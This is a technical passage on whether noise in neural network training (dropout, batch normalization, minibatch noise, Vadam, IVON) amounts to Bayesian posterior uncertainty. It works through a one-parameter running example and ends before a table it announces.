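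Ujváry, Telek and colleagues (2022) show in *Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference* that the penalty for noise with a general covariance $\Sigma$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma H)$. They also point out that this penalty can be negative around saddle points and maxima, so it measures sharpness only near a minimum.

In the running example with 1,000 numbers, the curvature is 1 for every value of $w$. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss everywhere and leaves the best $w$ where it was. The penalty has an effect only where the curvature varies, as in the version of the example that predicts the product $uv$ of two parameters. With independent noise on $u$ and $v$, the expected loss is

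$$\tfrac{1}{2}(uv - \bar y)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}(u^2+v^2) + \text{const}.$$

The noise now acts exactly like weight decay with coefficient 0.005. If $\bar y = 0.1$, the minimum moves from the whole valley $uv = 0.1$ to the two points $u = v = 0.3$ and $u = v = -0.3$, where the prediction is 0.09.

Multiplicative noise shrinks the estimate even with a single parameter. Under Gaussian dropout with variance $\alpha$, the expected loss in the running example is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-\bar y)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha w^2$ plus a constant, and the best $w$ is $\bar y/(1+\alpha)$. At a dropout rate of one half, $\alpha$ is 1 and the noise halves the estimate, which is too much shrinkage for one parameter fitted to 1,000 numbers. The university lecture *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference* (Grosse, 2022) treats dropout in general as the ordinary loss plus a regularizer, equal to the amount by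 which the noise raises the loss. For linear regression, this regularizer is a squared penalty on the weights, scaled by the variance of the features.

Minibatch noise has a comparable effect. Grosse summarizes a 2021 analysis by Smith and others, in which SGD with learning rate $\eta$ and minibatches of $M$ out of $N$ examples follows, on average, the downhill path of a modified loss:

$$\bar L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\lVert\nabla\bar L(w)\rVert^2 + \frac{N-M}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\eta}{4M}\,\mathrm{Tr}(C),$$

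where $C$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. In their experiments small minibatches gave better test accuracy than large ones, and this advantage disappeared once they added the penalty to the loss explicitly. On this evidence, the benefit of small minibatches comes from a change in where training goes, and one can have it without any spread in the weights.

### Benefits without averaging

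Part of the gain from training noise appears even when the network runs once with fixed parameters. If the noise helped because it represents a posterior, we would expect much of the gain to come from averaging predictions over it. Shekhovtsov and Flach kept minibatches of 32 images for the loss but computed the batch normalization statistics from those images plus 992 other random ones, which removes most of the noise. Validation accuracy fell from 93.0 to 92.4 per cent, each with a spread of 0.3, and validation loss got worse. The difference is small, as one would expect from such small noise. They also tested weight normalization, a deterministic alternative that divides by the length of the weight vector. Adding noise of the size found in batch normalization noticeably improved its validation accuracy and loss.

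Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) has no distribution over the weights. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Ujváry and colleagues compared SAM with Gaussian weight noise of matching size on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. SAM gave the best results on both. Random noise came close on CIFAR-10 but was clearly worse on CIFAR-100, possibly because limited computing power restricted the tuning.

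Theory also supports the regularizing effect. *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (2025) derives a bound on the gap between training and test error for gradient descent with weight noise, and the bound depends on the curvature of the loss. The result requires a strongly convex loss, which rules out neural networks, and it concerns test error, not uncertainty.

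A defender of the Bayesian reading can accept all of this. The expected loss in the expansion is the data term of the variational objective, so the data term already includes the curvature penalty. Ujváry and colleagues note that interest in flat minima began with the description-length argument for imprecise weights. The variational objective also fixes a defect of the curvature penalty. Measuring $u$ in units ten times as large makes the second derivative with respect to $u$ a hundred times as large, although no prediction changes. The KL term does not depend on the units.

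This reply shows that the two readings are compatible. It doesn't show that the width of the noise measures what the data leave uncertain, which is what users of uncertainty estimates need to know. Grosse has the same doubt about networks trained by full variational learning. He calls them a poor match to posterior uncertainty and says they really regularize the description length of the weights.

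### Noise that belongs to the outcomes

A critic can also accept that the noise is part of a probabilistic model but treat it as part of the model's distribution over outcomes, as Atanov and colleagues do with their random batch statistics. *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise* (2017) had already interpreted dropout and other noise in hidden units this way. Neither derivation uses a posterior over parameters.

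The practical difference shows when one predicts several outcomes together. Suppose that a network predicts a mean with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and that each outcome also varies around its mean with variance 1. If the noise expresses uncertainty about one parameter that all outcomes share, it shifts them all by the same amount. If each outcome has its own noise, the shifts largely cancel in an average. For the average of $n$ new outcomes, the variance of the prediction error is

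$$0.01 + \frac{1}{n} \quad \text{(shared)}, \qquad \frac{0.01}{n} + \frac{1}{n} \quad \text{(per example)}.$$

| Outcomes averaged | Error from the noise, shared | Error from the noise, per example | Total error, shared | Total error, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.1005 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1005 | 0.01005 |

For a single outcome the two models make identical predictions, so any score computed one prediction at a time, such as calibration error or negative log-likelihood, is the same for both. The difference matters to someone estimating the average result for 100 patients, because the noise adds an error of 0.1 to that average if it is uncertainty about the parameters, but only 0.01 if it is per-example noise. Monte Carlo dropout software normally draws a separate mask for each input without alerting the user to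 the choice, so adding up the predictions of one pass treats the noise as per-example noise. Treating it as uncertainty about the parameters requires using the same mask for all 100 inputs.

The training data are of little help. In the running example, per-example noise raises the variance of the numbers from 1 to 1.01, and detecting this at two standard errors would take about 80,000 numbers. Under the shared reading, the 1,000 numbers determine $w$ to within 0.032, so 0.1 is the wrong width anyway.

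*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) analyzes random data augmentation in the same framework as dropout. Flipping training images at random gives each example its own random draw, the training loss is again an average of logarithms, and averaging predictions over several altered copies of a test image improves accuracy. But a random flip gives no information about which weights are right, so neither a training loss of this form nor a gain from averaging shows that the noise is epistemic.

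The same paper keeps a posterior over the parameters $\theta$ alongside the per-example noise $z_i$. It multiplies the prior by the exponential of the averaged log-likelihood and calls the result the Jensen posterior:

$$p_J(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z_i}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, z_i, \theta)\big]\Big).$$

Dropout training with weight decay finds the peak of this distribution but not its width. In the running example, noise of standard deviation 0.1 only adds a constant to the exponent, so the Jensen posterior is the ordinary posterior, with standard deviation 0.032. On this reading, the 0.1 describes the outcomes, and the uncertainty about the parameter is 0.032, which ordinary training never computes.

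To justify dropout in Bayesian networks, the paper proves that a suitable change of prior turns the Jensen posterior into the exact posterior of the model with noise. It concedes that the result is in a sense vacuous, since reweighting the prior can produce any posterior, and the new prior depends on the dataset. The proof that the new prior is a proper distribution also contains an error. It takes the weighting factors to be at most 1, but Jensen's inequality makes them at least 1. In the running example the new prior grows roughly like $e^{4.45w^2}$, so it is not a proper distribution.

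### A prior without a posterior

The remaining objections concern the mathematics of particular constructions. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, needed only a few lines to prove that the log-uniform prior generally leaves no posterior. A likelihood that is continuous and positive at $w = 0$ stays above some number $r > 0$ on a small interval from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, and the constant that should normalize the posterior is at least

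$$\int_{-\delta}^{\delta} \frac{C}{|w|}\; r \; dw = \infty.$$

In the running example with $\bar y = 0.1$, the likelihood at $w = 0$ is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 per cent, of its peak, but the prior puts infinite mass right beside zero. If the prior is cut off at the smallest positive number that a computer can store at full precision, the posterior depends on the number format. In single precision, the cutoff is about $10^{-38}$, and 54 per cent of the posterior lies within 0.001 of zero. In double precision, the cutoff is about $10^{-308}$, and the share is 91 per cent, although the data are the same.

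Training with this prior works anyway, because the variational objective does not require the normalizing constant. Hron and colleagues derived the KL term exactly and found that it depends only on the ratio $m^2/(2s^2)$, where $m$ and $s$ are the approximate posterior's mean and spread, and that it always increases with this ratio. Minimizing it pushes weights towards zero or towards wide noise, while the data term pulls them towards the best fit. The KL term is therefore a usable penalty, and it can be multiplied by any constant because no posterior fixes its coefficient. They also conclude that Bayesian arguments cannot explain the sparsity in versions of the method that learn the dropout rates and set many weights to zero.

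Others replaced the prior. *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes* (2018) gives each weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and fits the prior's variance $v$ to the data. For an approximate posterior $\mathcal{N}(m, s^2)$, the KL term is smallest at $v = m^2 + s^2$, where it equals

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{m^2}{s^2}\right).$$

Under Gaussian dropout, $s^2 = \alpha m^2$, so the KL term becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + 1/\alpha)$, which does not depend on $m$. Gaussian dropout at a fixed rate therefore also matches a proper prior. In the paper's experiments, where the rates are learned, the new objective behaved almost identically to the old one.

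This answers the proof of Hron and colleagues, but it requires choosing a prior variance for each weight after seeing the data. In the running example with $\bar y = 0.1$ and a dropout rate of one half, the fitted prior has a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 1 for the original prior. Such a prior changes with the estimate instead of being fixed in advance, much like the moving prior on the scale and bias in batch normalization.

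### Approximate posteriors on lines and points

Even a proper prior does not help if the approximate posterior is singular, meaning that it puts all its probability on a set that has zero probability under the prior. For example, if two weights leaving a unit have trained values 1 and 2, and dropout multiplies both by the same Gaussian factor, the noisy pair always lies on the line through the origin where the second weight is twice the first. A Gaussian prior over the plane gives any single line probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite whatever the trained values are, and cannot be minimized. Treating only the shared factor as random avoids this problem but, as with batch normalization, leaves the weights without a posterior.

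Hron and colleagues tested their quasi-KL divergence on a problem with a known answer, approximating a full Gaussian by one that lives on a lower-dimensional subspace. The best approximation keeps the directions in which the full Gaussian is widest, with the correct variance in each, as principal component analysis does. For a posterior with variances 0.001 and 0.1 in two directions, a one-dimensional approximation would keep the second direction exactly and drop the first. This is encouraging because the second direction has the most epistemic uncertainty. But the optimizer in this test could choose both the line and the width, whereas in dropout the line must pass through the origin and the dropout rate sets the width.

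Le Folgoc and colleagues make this point about ordinary dropout. If each of $P$ weights is either kept or dropped, the approximate posterior consists of $2^P$ isolated points. With two weights trained to $m_1$ and $m_2$, the four points are $(m_1, m_2)$, $(m_1, 0)$, $(0, m_2)$ and $(0,0)$. The approximation has these four points even if the true posterior has a single peak, and training can move them only by changing $m_1$ and $m_2$.

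They fitted a model with ten weights, each multiplying a bump-shaped function, to data generated by the same kind of model. None of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ dropout settings equalled the true weights, so the true model had probability zero under the dropout distribution. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for five Gaussian approximations.

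The zero and the infinity are weak evidence, because any finite set of points gives the same result, even a thousand samples from the exact posterior, which would predict very well. The location of the points is better evidence. Suppose $\bar y = 5$ in the running example and dropout keeps $w$ with probability 0.9. Nine draws in ten then give 5 and one gives 0, although the exact posterior has standard deviation 0.03 around 5. In practice nobody drops such a parameter, because it acts as a bias, but then Monte Carlo dropout assigns it no uncertainty. In a wide network, dropping one unit among many changes the prediction far less, so only comparison with exact posteriors can show how large the error is there.

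### Dropout noise as a prior

Another reply, from Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2018) in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, treats the noise as part of the prior instead of an approximate posterior. If a weight has a Gaussian prior and is multiplied by a random factor, the product's distribution is called a scale mixture. For dropout this is the spike-and-slab prior, under which a weight is exactly zero with the dropout probability and otherwise comes from the Gaussian. The equivalence is exact for networks of any depth, because the factor acts on the weights before the activation function. Dropout training with weight decay then maximizes a lower bound on the log-posterior of the weights, averaged over the random factors.

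The objections of Hron and colleagues do not apply here, because no singular distribution or log-uniform prior is involved. The complaint that dropout noise does not shrink with more data does not apply either, because a prior is not supposed to shrink.

This reading also suggests an improvement to training, which is to average the probabilities from several noise settings before taking the logarithm. This gives a tighter bound. Nalisnick and colleagues tried it on seven small regression datasets. Test error and test log-likelihood both improved on six and got worse on the seventh, wine quality. The figures for ordinary dropout came from Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gain.

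However, this reply weakens the case for dropout as an estimate of uncertainty, because training finds one best setting of the weights and never updates the random factors. In the running example with $\bar y = 0.1$ and a standard Gaussian slab, a prior probability of 10 per cent that the weight is zero should fall to 2.3 per cent after 1,000 numbers. With $\bar y = 5$ it should fall almost to zero. Monte Carlo dropout still drops the weight 10 per cent of the time in both cases. Le Folgoc and colleagues make the same criticism. They describe Monte Carlo dropout as a model with a sparsity prior that fits the weights at a single point but draws the masks from the prior, when it should fit the masks to the data too. To get more than a single best setting, Nalisnick and colleagues replaced dropout training with a variational method that learns a mean and a variance for every weight.

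## The argument that the noise has to be learned

Some researchers accept the link between noisy training and variational learning only if training also fits the noise distribution. Ordinary training follows the gradient of the data term with respect to the centre of $q$ but not its width. A person picks the width, or it follows from the minibatch size, and neither method reflects what the data leave uncertain. Fitting the width takes a rule for updating it and something, normally the KL term, to stop it from shrinking to zero. Graves trained a mean and a spread for every weight, as did Blundell and colleagues. Newer methods do this with little more computation than ordinary training, so one can compare learned noise with the noise in ordinary networks.

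### Learned noise on the scales

Shekhovtsov and Flach made this comparison for batch normalization. In the same nine-layer image classifier, they replaced batch normalization with a deterministic method. One choice was weight normalization. The other was analytic normalization, which passes means and variances through the layers to approximate the activation statistics of the whole training set. They then multiplied the output of each unit by a random scale $S$:

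$$\left(\frac{w^\top x - \mu}{\sigma} + b\right) S, \qquad q(S) = \mathcal{N}(m, s^2)$$

Training adjusts $w$, $b$, $m$ and $s$. The prior on $S$ is $\mathcal{N}(1, 10^2)$, because they did not expect a layer to need rescaling by more than a factor of ten. The KL term for one scale is then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{10}{s} + \frac{s^2 + (m-1)^2}{200} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Only the logarithm favors a wider distribution. At $s = 0.3$ its slope is about a thousand times that of the $s^2$ term, so the width depends almost entirely on the logarithm and the data term. A prior ten times as wide would give almost the same noise, which weakens the objection that an arbitrary prior determines the result.

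The logarithm's slope, $-1/s$, also grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero, which can destabilize SGD with momentum. Shekhovtsov and Flach therefore trained a variable $u$ and set $s = e^u$ for negative $u$ and $s = u + 1$ otherwise, which keeps the slopes of both $s$ and $\log s$ bounded. Training still occasionally diverged.

The table compares the learned noise, relative to the mean scale, with the scale noise they measured in the network with batch normalization.

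| Layer | Learned (analytic normalization) | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.026 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.041 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.045 |
| 9 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

The learned noise is 7 to 14 times as large as batch normalization's in the first eight layers and a third as large in the last. If the variational objective is the right standard, batch normalization has the wrong amount of noise in every layer, and averaging predictions over random minibatches explores a much narrower range of scales than is compatible with the data. The ratios are only approximate because the two rows come from networks with different normalization methods, but that difference is unlikely to account for a factor of ten.

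The learned distribution covers only 1,258 random scales, while the network's roughly 1.4 million weights remain point estimates. Shekhovtsov and Flach also trained on randomly shifted and flipped images, which again makes it unclear how many examples $N$ should count. Validation loss improved markedly, but they left the usefulness of the learned uncertainty to future work.

Noise of a fixed size need not have a fixed effect. Suppose a layer of rectified linear units adds noise of standard deviation 0.1 to its activations. Training can multiply the weights before the noise by ten and divide the weights after it by ten. The network computes the same function, but the noise now has a tenth of the effect. Placing the noise after a normalization layer prevents this, because normalization also fixes the size of the signal.

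### Adam with perturbed weights

Learning a width for every weight seems to double the number of trained parameters. Khan, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam*, avoid this by reusing a number that the optimizer already stores. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps a running average $v$ of each weight's squared gradients and divides the steps by its square root. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $s_0$, the best width for an independent Gaussian on one weight satisfies

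$$\frac{1}{s^2} = N c + \frac{1}{s_0^2},$$

where $c$ is the curvature of the average loss per example, averaged over $q$. When the model fits well, the average squared gradient of single examples is close to the curvature, so $v$ can stand in for $c$. Khan and colleagues call the resulting optimizer Vadam, for variational Adam. Here $m$ is the centre of $q$, $a$ is a running average of gradients, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $t$ counts the steps.

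| Step | Adam | Vadam |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the weights | $w = m$ | $w = m + s\,\varepsilon$, with $s = 1/\sqrt{Nv + 1/s_0^2}$ |
| Compute the gradient at $w$ | $g = -\nabla \log p(D_i \mid w)$ | the same |
| Average the gradients | $a \leftarrow \gamma_1 a + (1-\gamma_1)\, g$ | $a \leftarrow \gamma_1 a + (1-\gamma_1)\big(g + \frac{m}{N s_0^2}\big)$ |
| Average the squared gradients | $v \leftarrow \gamma_2 v + (1-\gamma_2)\, g^2$ | the same |
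| Correct for the start at zero | $\hat a = \frac{a}{1-\gamma_1^t}$, $\hat v = \frac{v}{1-\gamma_2^t}$ | the same |
| Move the centre | $m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,\frac{\hat a}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \delta}$ | $m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,\frac{\hat a}{\sqrt{\hat v} + 1/(N s_0^2)}$ |

Vadam modifies Adam without storing anything extra. It evaluates the gradient at perturbed weights, with noise whose size is computed from $v$. It adds the gradient of the prior, which pulls the centre towards zero like weight decay. It also replaces $\delta$, a small constant that prevents division by zero, with a number derived from the prior.

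The weak point is the squared gradient. A training program normally computes the gradient of a whole minibatch and squares that, instead of squaring the gradient of each example and then averaging. Khan and colleagues prove that the expected value of the squared minibatch gradient is

$$\kappa\,\overline{g_i^2} + (1-\kappa)\,\bar g^{\,2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{N-M}{N-1},$$

where $\overline{g_i^2}$ is the average squared gradient of single examples and $\bar g$ is the gradient of the full dataset. With one example per minibatch, $\kappa$ is 1 and the estimate is as intended. With the full dataset, $\kappa$ is 0 and only the square of the full gradient remains, which contains no second-order information.

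In the running example with 1,000 numbers, the average squared gradient at a perturbed weight works out at $\kappa + s^2$. Inserting this into the formula for $s$ gives the width at which Vadam settles:

| Minibatch size | Width of $q$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.164 |

The exact posterior width is 0.032, so Vadam finds it with single examples and overestimates it fivefold with minibatches of 100. Vadam fits its noise to the data, but the result still depends on the minibatch size, as in batch normalization. Experiments showed the same dependence. In a logistic regression on breast cancer data, Vadam's distribution came closer to the best independent Gaussian as the minibatch shrank. On handwritten digits, its test loss was about as good as that of the best Gaussian, but its distribution was clearly further from that Gaussian than the one from per-example squaring.

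Khan and colleagues also derived a version without the KL term, VadaGrad. It adds up squared gradients instead of averaging them, so the widths of $q$ can only fall, and $q$ very probably shrinks to a point. When they trained a controller for a simulated running robot, Vadam and VadaGrad both learned faster than plain SGD and SGD with a standard exploration method. Noise that very probably vanishes with training was therefore also useful for exploration, so success at exploration is weak evidence that the noise represents a posterior.

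### IVON and its curvature estimate

The optimizer IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) avoids squared gradients. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, used it to train language models of up to 773 million parameters from scratch. It keeps a centre $m$ and a curvature estimate $h$ for each weight, and each step has five parts:

1. Draw $w = m + s\,\varepsilon$ with $s = 1/\sqrt{N_e(h+\delta)}$, where $N_e$ is the effective sample size and $\delta$ is the weight decay, and compute the minibatch gradient $g$ of the average loss at $w$.
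2. Estimate the curvature from this one perturbation: $\hat h = g\,(w-m)/s^2$.
3. Update the running curvature: $h \leftarrow h + d + \frac{d^2}{2(h+\delta)}$, where $d = (1-\beta_2)(\hat h - h)$.
4. Update the average gradient: $a \leftarrow \beta_1 a + (1-\beta_1)\, g$.
5. Move the centre: $m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,\frac{a/(1-\beta_1^t) + \delta m}{h+\delta}$.

The second part works because $\hat h = g\varepsilon/s$ estimates the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves upward, the gradient $g$ is larger when the perturbation is positive and smaller when it is negative, so $g\varepsilon$ is positive on average. For Gaussian noise, integration by parts shows that the average of $\hat h$ is exactly the average curvature. Ordinary noisy training computes both $g$ and $\varepsilon$ at every step but never multiplies them.

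In the running example, $\hat h$ averages 1, the true curvature, at every minibatch size, so Vadam's bias disappears. With $N_e = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the width converges to 0.032. But single estimates are very noisy. With minibatches of 100, their standard deviation is 3.3 and about 40 per cent are negative. Shen and colleagues therefore average over a very long window, typically with $\beta_2 = 1 - 10^{-5}$, which reduces the standard deviation of $h$ to about 0.007.

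A run of negative estimates could still make $h+\delta$ negative, and the width would then be undefined. The last term in the update of $h$, which comes from earlier work by Lin, Schmidt and Khan, prevents this. Writing $A$ for the old value of $h+\delta$, the new value is

$$A + d + \frac{d^2}{2A} = \frac{(A+d)^2 + A^2}{2A} \;\geq\; \frac{A}{2},$$

so one step can at most halve it.

IVON stores as many numbers per weight as Adam. Training a small image classifier took the same time with either optimizer, while training language models of 125 and 355 million parameters took about 20 per cent longer with IVON. Shen and colleagues report that IVON does not work well in networks with batch normalization, but leave the reason open. They also report that it is sensitive to the initial value of $h$, which sets the size of the noise at the start, so a person still has some influence on the noise.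 In one image classifier, training failed completely when this value was 0.001 and worked best at 0.5.

That person can control the width more directly through the effective sample size. Setting $N_e = N$ gives the ordinary variational objective. With $\delta$ fixed, any other value gives a tempered posterior with temperature $N/N_e$, and the width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_e}$. Using 4,000 in the running example would halve the width to 0.016. Shen and colleagues mostly kept $N_e$ close to $N$, but chose larger values to stabilize short fine-tuning runs on very small datasets. They warn that too large a value collapses the posterior, leaving it with little benefit.

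### IVON in 2026

Recent work with IVON shows how far users depart from $N_e = N$. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) uses IVON for reinforcement learning with language models. The model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing if all 16 succeed or all 16 fail. Drawing several sets of weights from $q$ and using each to write some of the solutions makes the solutions more varied. On two 7-billion-parameter models, this gave better average results than the usual method with a single set of weights.

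They treat $N_e$ as an inverse temperature and tune it to $10^9$ for one model and $10^{10}$ for the other. The training set has about 17,000 problems. Counting every word fragment the model could have written during the run gives at most 1.2 billion data points, which is near the smaller value. But both models trained on the same problems, so the tenfold difference in $N_e$ cannot come from the data. In addition, the loss is a reward signal rather than a negative log-likelihood, so Bayes' rule alone does not define a posterior for it.

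It is also unclear how much the data shaped this noise. After the preliminary fine-tuning, fewer than 8 per cent of the curvature values had moved more than 10 per cent from their common starting value. It made no noticeable difference whether the reinforcement learning started from these values or from a constant. Because the reinforcement learning used a $\beta_2$ of 0.9999, the constant still has a weight of about 95 per cent in the running average after the 559 steps of training. Yet when Venkatkrishna and colleagues replaced IVON's noise with fixed noise of the same overall size, the method did worse than the usual one without parameter noise. The small adjustments therefore seem to matter, at least for exploration.

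Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, used IVON to measure uncertainty in a six-layer transformer trained to infer a hidden rule of modular arithmetic from examples in its prompt. Epistemic uncertainty on new inputs fell sharply once the model had trained on enough rules to handle ones it had not seen. A last-layer Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the final layer after ordinary training, showed the same drop, so the result does not depend on noisy training. Corrupting the labels in the prompt raised both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Qchohi and Rossi found this slightly surprising, because one might expect a corrupted prompt to raise mainly epistemic uncertainty by making the rule harder to infer.

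In *DP-IVON-GRADSQ*, Jamoussi, Dridi and colleagues (2026) adapt IVON to differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the result. They clip the gradient of each example and add Gaussian noise to the average. IVON's estimate would multiply this privacy noise by the weight perturbation, so they return to squared gradients and subtract the known variance of the privacy noise, replacing negative results with zero.

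This choice makes the width depend on minibatch size again. Jamoussi and colleagues also multiply the squared gradient by $N_e$, which is already in the formula for the width, so the sample size is counted twice. Without clipping and privacy noise, the width in the running example would be about 0.010 with minibatches of 100 and 0.001 with single examples, instead of 0.032. On an image dataset, the optimizer was competitive with standard private optimizers except under strong privacy, but its widths differ from those of the variational objective.

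### Training the covariance without a KL term

All these methods except VadaGrad keep the KL term, and without it VadaGrad's independent widths shrink toward zero. Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, also drop the KL term but still obtain a distribution with nonzero width. They train a mean $m$ and a matrix $R$, which gives the covariance $\Sigma = RR^\top$, on the expected loss alone.

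Their Theorem 1 concerns linear regression with $P$ parameters and $N < P$ training examples. Gradient descent starts from $m_0$ and $R_0$, the mean and covariance factor of a Gaussian prior. If the learning rates let it converge to a global minimum of the expected loss, it reaches the distribution closest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance among all those in the family that attain this minimum. The theorem also holds for SGD and for momentum.

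The 2-Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability, in root mean square, to turn one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians on a single parameter its square is

$$W_2^2 = (m - m_0)^2 + (s - s_0)^2.$$

It stays finite when $s$ is zero, whereas the KL divergence becomes infinite.

The expected loss explains why the covariance survives. For label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ it is, up to a constant,

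$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big(\lVert y - Xm\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(X\Sigma X^\top)\Big),$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. The second part grows only with variance that changes predictions on the training inputs. Its gradient with respect to $R$ is $X^\top X R/\sigma^2$. Gradient descent therefore reduces the width to zero along the training inputs and never touches it in directions perpendicular to all of them. With more parameters than examples, such directions always exist.

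The effect of the missing KL term is visible in an equation that Qchohi and Rossi use for Gaussian variational learning in linear regression. With the KL term, the covariance changes over training time according to

$$\frac{d\Sigma}{dt} = 2I - A\Sigma - \Sigma A,$$

where $A$ is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood plus that of the prior. The constant $2I$ comes from the KL term, which rewards spread, and $\Sigma$ settles at $A^{-1}$, the exact posterior covariance. Without the KL term, $2I$ and the prior's part of $A$ disappear. What remains is the motion that gradient descent on $R$ produces, in which the width decays wherever there is data and stays constant elsewhere.

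A model with two weights, a $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ prior and one training example shows the difference. The input is $(1,1)$ and the label is 1, so the data give information only about the sum of the weights.

| | Trained without the KL term | Exact posterior, label variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 1, with width 0 | 0.67, with width 0.82 |
| Difference of the weights | 0, with width 1.41 | 0, with width 1.41 |

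Both distributions keep the prior's full uncertainty about the difference, which the example does not constrain, but they differ on the sum. Every model drawn from the distribution of Wenger and colleagues fits the training data exactly, so if the label is wrong, they all reproduce the error. With this prior, this distribution is the exact posterior for noise-free labels. The same is true for any prior in which the parameters are independent and have equal widths, but not for priors in general.

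The result depends on letting the weights vary together. In the example, every draw has $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so the two weights are perfectly anticorrelated. If each weight had its own independent width, the trace would be $s_1^2 + s_2^2$, and training would reduce both widths to zero, the same collapse as in VadaGrad. Methods with independent noise for each weight, including Vadam and IVON, therefore cannot drop the KL term.

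Wenger and colleagues also prove that the trained distribution equals that of an ensemble of linear models, each initialized with a random draw from the prior and trained separately. A second theorem extends the Wasserstein result to binary classification when a straight boundary can separate the classes. In that case the mean has to be rescaled, because the exponential loss has no minimum and so the weights grow without limit.

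Neither theorem covers deep networks, where Wenger and colleagues expect the implicit penalty to be more complex. Even in the linear case, the form of the penalty for other ways of writing the covariance is an open problem. Their networks use random weights only in the input and output layers, with a low-rank covariance, and draw one set of weights per step. They gave competitive results on image benchmarks, but the theory does not identify the distribution they learned. The theorem also excludes models with more data than parameters. The running example has one parameter and 1,000 numbers, so training without the KL term would shrink the width from 0.032 to zero.

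### What ordinary training lacks

Each method sets a different standard, and ordinary training falls short of each in a different way.

| Standard | What determines the width | What ordinary training lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shekhovtsov and Flach | The data term and the KL term for each unit's scale | Any update of the width. Batch normalization gets its noise from the minibatch and the layer, dropout from a chosen rate. |
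| Vadam and IVON | The number of examples times the curvature, plus the prior | Noise matched to each weight's curvature, and a weight decay derived from a prior |
| Wenger and colleagues | The initial covariance, which training reduces where there is data | A trainable covariance. Fixed noise never vanishes along the training inputs, and a single network is only one member of the ensemble. |

Tuning the dropout rate on validation data fits the noise, but only by choosing the width that gives the best predictions, and predictions can barely change with the width, as in the running example. The learning rate formula of Mandt and colleagues comes closer to the standard, since it adjusts one number to minimize the KL divergence to the posterior. But practitioners usually choose learning rates for speed and accuracy.

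One can also compute widths after training from the squared gradients that Adam has stored. These are the right kind of information, but the method has the same minibatch problem, and without weight perturbations its error is larger than Vadam's. With minibatches of 100, it gives a width of 0.32 in the running example, ten times that of the posterior.

The middle position is strongest as a rule about procedure. Nobody knows the right width for a real network in advance, so someone who fixes it by hand has no particular reason to expect the noise to match the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. Learning the noise is not strictly necessary, because someone who happened to inject noise of 0.032 in the running example would have the exact posterior. It is also not sufficient, as Vadam's widths and the tuned $N_e$ show.

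## Does the noise shrink as data accumulates?

Variational learning with a KL term ties the width of the noise to the number of examples, but ordinary training does not. A posterior narrows as evidence accumulates, while a dropout rate of one half stays at one half whether the network trains on a thousand images or a million.

### The running example with more data

Take $N$ numbers with variance 1 and mean $\bar y$, the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ on $w$, and $q = \mathcal{N}(m, s^2)$. Give the KL term a weight $\lambda$, so that $\lambda = 1$ is the proper variational objective. Up to constants, the objective is

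$$F(m,s) = \frac{N}{2}\Big[(m-\bar y)^2 + s^2\Big] + \lambda\Big[\frac{m^2+s^2}{2} - \log s\Big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $Ns + \lambda s - \lambda/s = 0$, and therefore

$$s^2 = \frac{\lambda}{N+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the variance is $1/(N+1)$, the exact answer. With $\lambda = 0$ no other term offsets $Ns^2/2$, so the width falls to zero, as it does in VadaGrad. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the variance is $1/(10N+1)$, about ten times too small. The result is the posterior you would get by counting every number ten times.

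For comparison, suppose training adds noise to $w$ with a fixed standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{32} \approx 0.18$, the same as the shift noise that batch normalization produces in a fully connected layer with minibatches of 32. The table gives the standard deviation of $w$ in each case.

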